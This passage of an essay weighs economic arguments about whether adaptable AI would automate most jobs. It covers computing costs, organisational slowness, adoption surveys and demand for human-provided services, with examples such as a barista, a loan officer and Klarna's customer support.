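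The people and machines in the model have fixed skills, so it makes no difference whether an AI learned to code in an afternoon or from millions of examples. The model also assumes that wages adjust freely, but employers are often reluctant to cut pay, so they might first respond to cheap AI by hiring fewer people. If well-paid occupations lost many jobs without an earlier fall in wages, that would be evidence against the prediction.

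The importance of coordination depends on whether AI systems remain bad at it. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. But in *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick suggests that this weakness may be temporary. He had expected people to need a long time to work out how to organise groups of agents, but now says he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too. He bases this on his impression from using new products and gives no measurements of how well the agents coordinate.

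A system that learned as readily as a person could presumably learn to work with others about as well as a person. It would then be something like the minimal AGI in the example, which lowers everyone's wages but puts nobody out of work. That result depends partly on demand, because one of the example's two markets is large enough to absorb the AI's output as well as everyone else's. In an occupation where demand has little room to grow, such as mortgage lending, the same AI could replace many people.

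### Work that isn't worth the computing power

Restrepo (2025) makes a stronger assumption, that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He still concludes that people may keep some of the work, because the computing power could be more valuable elsewhere.

In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports the economist's distinction between *bottleneck work*, which is essential for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary work*, which isn't. Lichtenberg's examples of bottleneck work are producing energy and advancing science, and those of supplementary work are hospitality, design and customer support. In the economist's account, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work but may never do some of the supplementary work.

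Suppose a fusion laboratory would pay $60 for the computing power needed to replace a barista for an hour. If the barista will work for $20, the café has no reason to outbid the laboratory, even if the AI makes better coffee.

The cost of computing also limits how much the barista can earn, since nobody will pay her more than it would cost to replace her. In Restrepo's model, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce people's work. Computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Workers as a group still earn more than they did before AGI, though some may earn less.

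If Restrepo is right, people could still do a large share of jobs even if a system could learn all of them, so adaptability might not be enough to automate most work. Lichtenberg's headline goes further than Restrepo's paper. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, but doesn't claim that this must be true of most jobs.

The argument relies on computing power staying expensive compared with people. If the café could replace the barista for $2 an hour, she would have to accept less than $2 to keep her job, and she couldn't live on that. Today's costs don't settle whether computing power will stay that expensive. Astra cost about twenty times as much as human testers on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a chatbot can answer a simple question about a refund very cheaply.

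Customer support is an awkward example for Restrepo, who treats it as inessential for growth, because companies such as Klarna began automating it early. Employers decide what to automate by comparing their own costs, not by considering whether the work matters to the whole economy. Restrepo could reply that his result is about the long run, when bottleneck work may have driven up the price of computing. The strongest evidence against him would be cafés and call centres replacing their staff even while laboratories and power companies were competing for the same computers.

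According to Restrepo, wages change gradually and workers have time to move to other work if the main limit is the supply of computers, but wages can change suddenly if the main limit is what the algorithms can do. In the second case, people earn a large premium while machines can't do their work, and lose it once an algorithm for that work appears. A new method that gave AI human-level adaptability might cause such a sudden change in many occupations at once, if there were enough computers to run it.

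### Weak systems or slow organisations

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI won't be a milestone like the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and had immediate effects. They think no particular level of AI ability would be so obvious or change the economy so quickly. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because firms had to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise, and governments had to adapt the law. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace.

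Their main example is an imagined system much better than OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The imagined system can find almost anything online and run any program it needs, but it can't learn a new skill from experience unless someone retrains it. They think it could meet some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks.

The argument is therefore strongest for AI that isn't very adaptable. A new loan officer does much of the work of fitting into a bank herself. She learns its software, whom to ask about land titles, and how her manager likes reports. An AI that could do the same would remove many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which is essentially Patel's point about skilled immigrants. It still couldn't give itself permission to lend, or change the law on who is responsible for a bad audit.

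Competition could also spread automation even if existing organisations are slow to change. In the example where twelve people lose their jobs, no human firm has to reorganise, because AI-only firms undercut them all. A new bank designed around AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone at an old bank to change. Narayanan and Kapoor would look wrong about the pace if firms like that took over several industries within a few years, and right if adaptable AI were cheap for a decade and most banks still made loans much as they do now.

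The available evidence on adoption doesn't clearly separate the effects of AI's limitations from those of firms' slowness to use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average. This low use may explain why AI hadn't helped much, or AI may not have been useful enough for them to use it more.

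*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no noticeable effect on either, even in occupations where many people used them. This result does not yet support the idea that wages change first, but the chatbots in the study were far less capable than a minimal AGI.

A better comparison is between teams in the same company, since they have access to the same AI. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* reports that executives at very different companies say a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times as productive, and are finishing projects that used to take dozens of people months. They say the companies as a whole haven't had a similar boost, and the fast teams have caused conflict with departments such as legal and marketing.

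If these stories are accurate, weak AI can't be the whole explanation, because the same systems help some teams enormously. But executives may remember the most impressive teams and exaggerate what they did. Those teams may also have had unusually suitable projects, such as ones where they could check the results themselves.

Software development has weak links too. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a new feature, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI triples the speed of writing code, the whole process takes 80% as long, so the company can release only 25% more features in the same time. Even that gain depends on the company wanting more features and customers using them.

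Weak adaptability could itself make organisations slow. Mollick's team used a version of Claude inside the chat program Slack. Everyone gave it orders and it produced a lot of material, but its role was unclear to both the team and Claude. A new employee usually works out their role within a few weeks by watching what colleagues do and noticing what annoys them. Much of what looks like a problem with the organisation could therefore go away if the AI were better at learning on the job.

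### Work that people want from people

Imas thinks that even if machines can do everything, there may still be a *relational sector* of goods and services that are worth more because a person was involved. For example, computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, but people still prefer to watch other people play. Better learning wouldn't help a machine much here, because viewers already know that it plays better.

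Patel doubts that work like this can remain a large part of the economy. People will pay baristas and dancers, but they will also buy goods from automated factories. The factories won't pay for human baristas and will spend mostly on machines and materials from other automated firms, so money will keep flowing out of the human part of the economy.

Suppose 80% of all spending goes on building more machines, people spend half of the remaining 20% on services from other people, and machines do everything else. Wages would then make up about 10% of the economy, compared with about 60% today. If only 20% of spending went on new machines, people would have to spend three-quarters of the remaining 80% on services from other people to keep wages at their current share.

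How people would spend their money is hard to predict. Imas says economists lack good data on how demand changes with price, and that nobody properly tracks which jobs are appearing and disappearing. If the relational sector grew large enough, people could still do most work even if machines were able to do all of it. In that case, adaptability would not be enough to automate most work.

Some people may also prefer human service only because the AI service is bad. When Klarna began recruiting human agents again, some of its customers may have wanted a person however good the chatbot was, and others because the chatbot had got their refund wrong. A company could measure the preference for people by offering human and AI service of the same quality, telling customers which was which, and seeing how much more they would pay for the person. Most applicants for an ordinary mortgage would probably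 choose a lower interest rate over a human loan officer, but the owners of the sawmill might pay extra for one who would come out and look at the timber.
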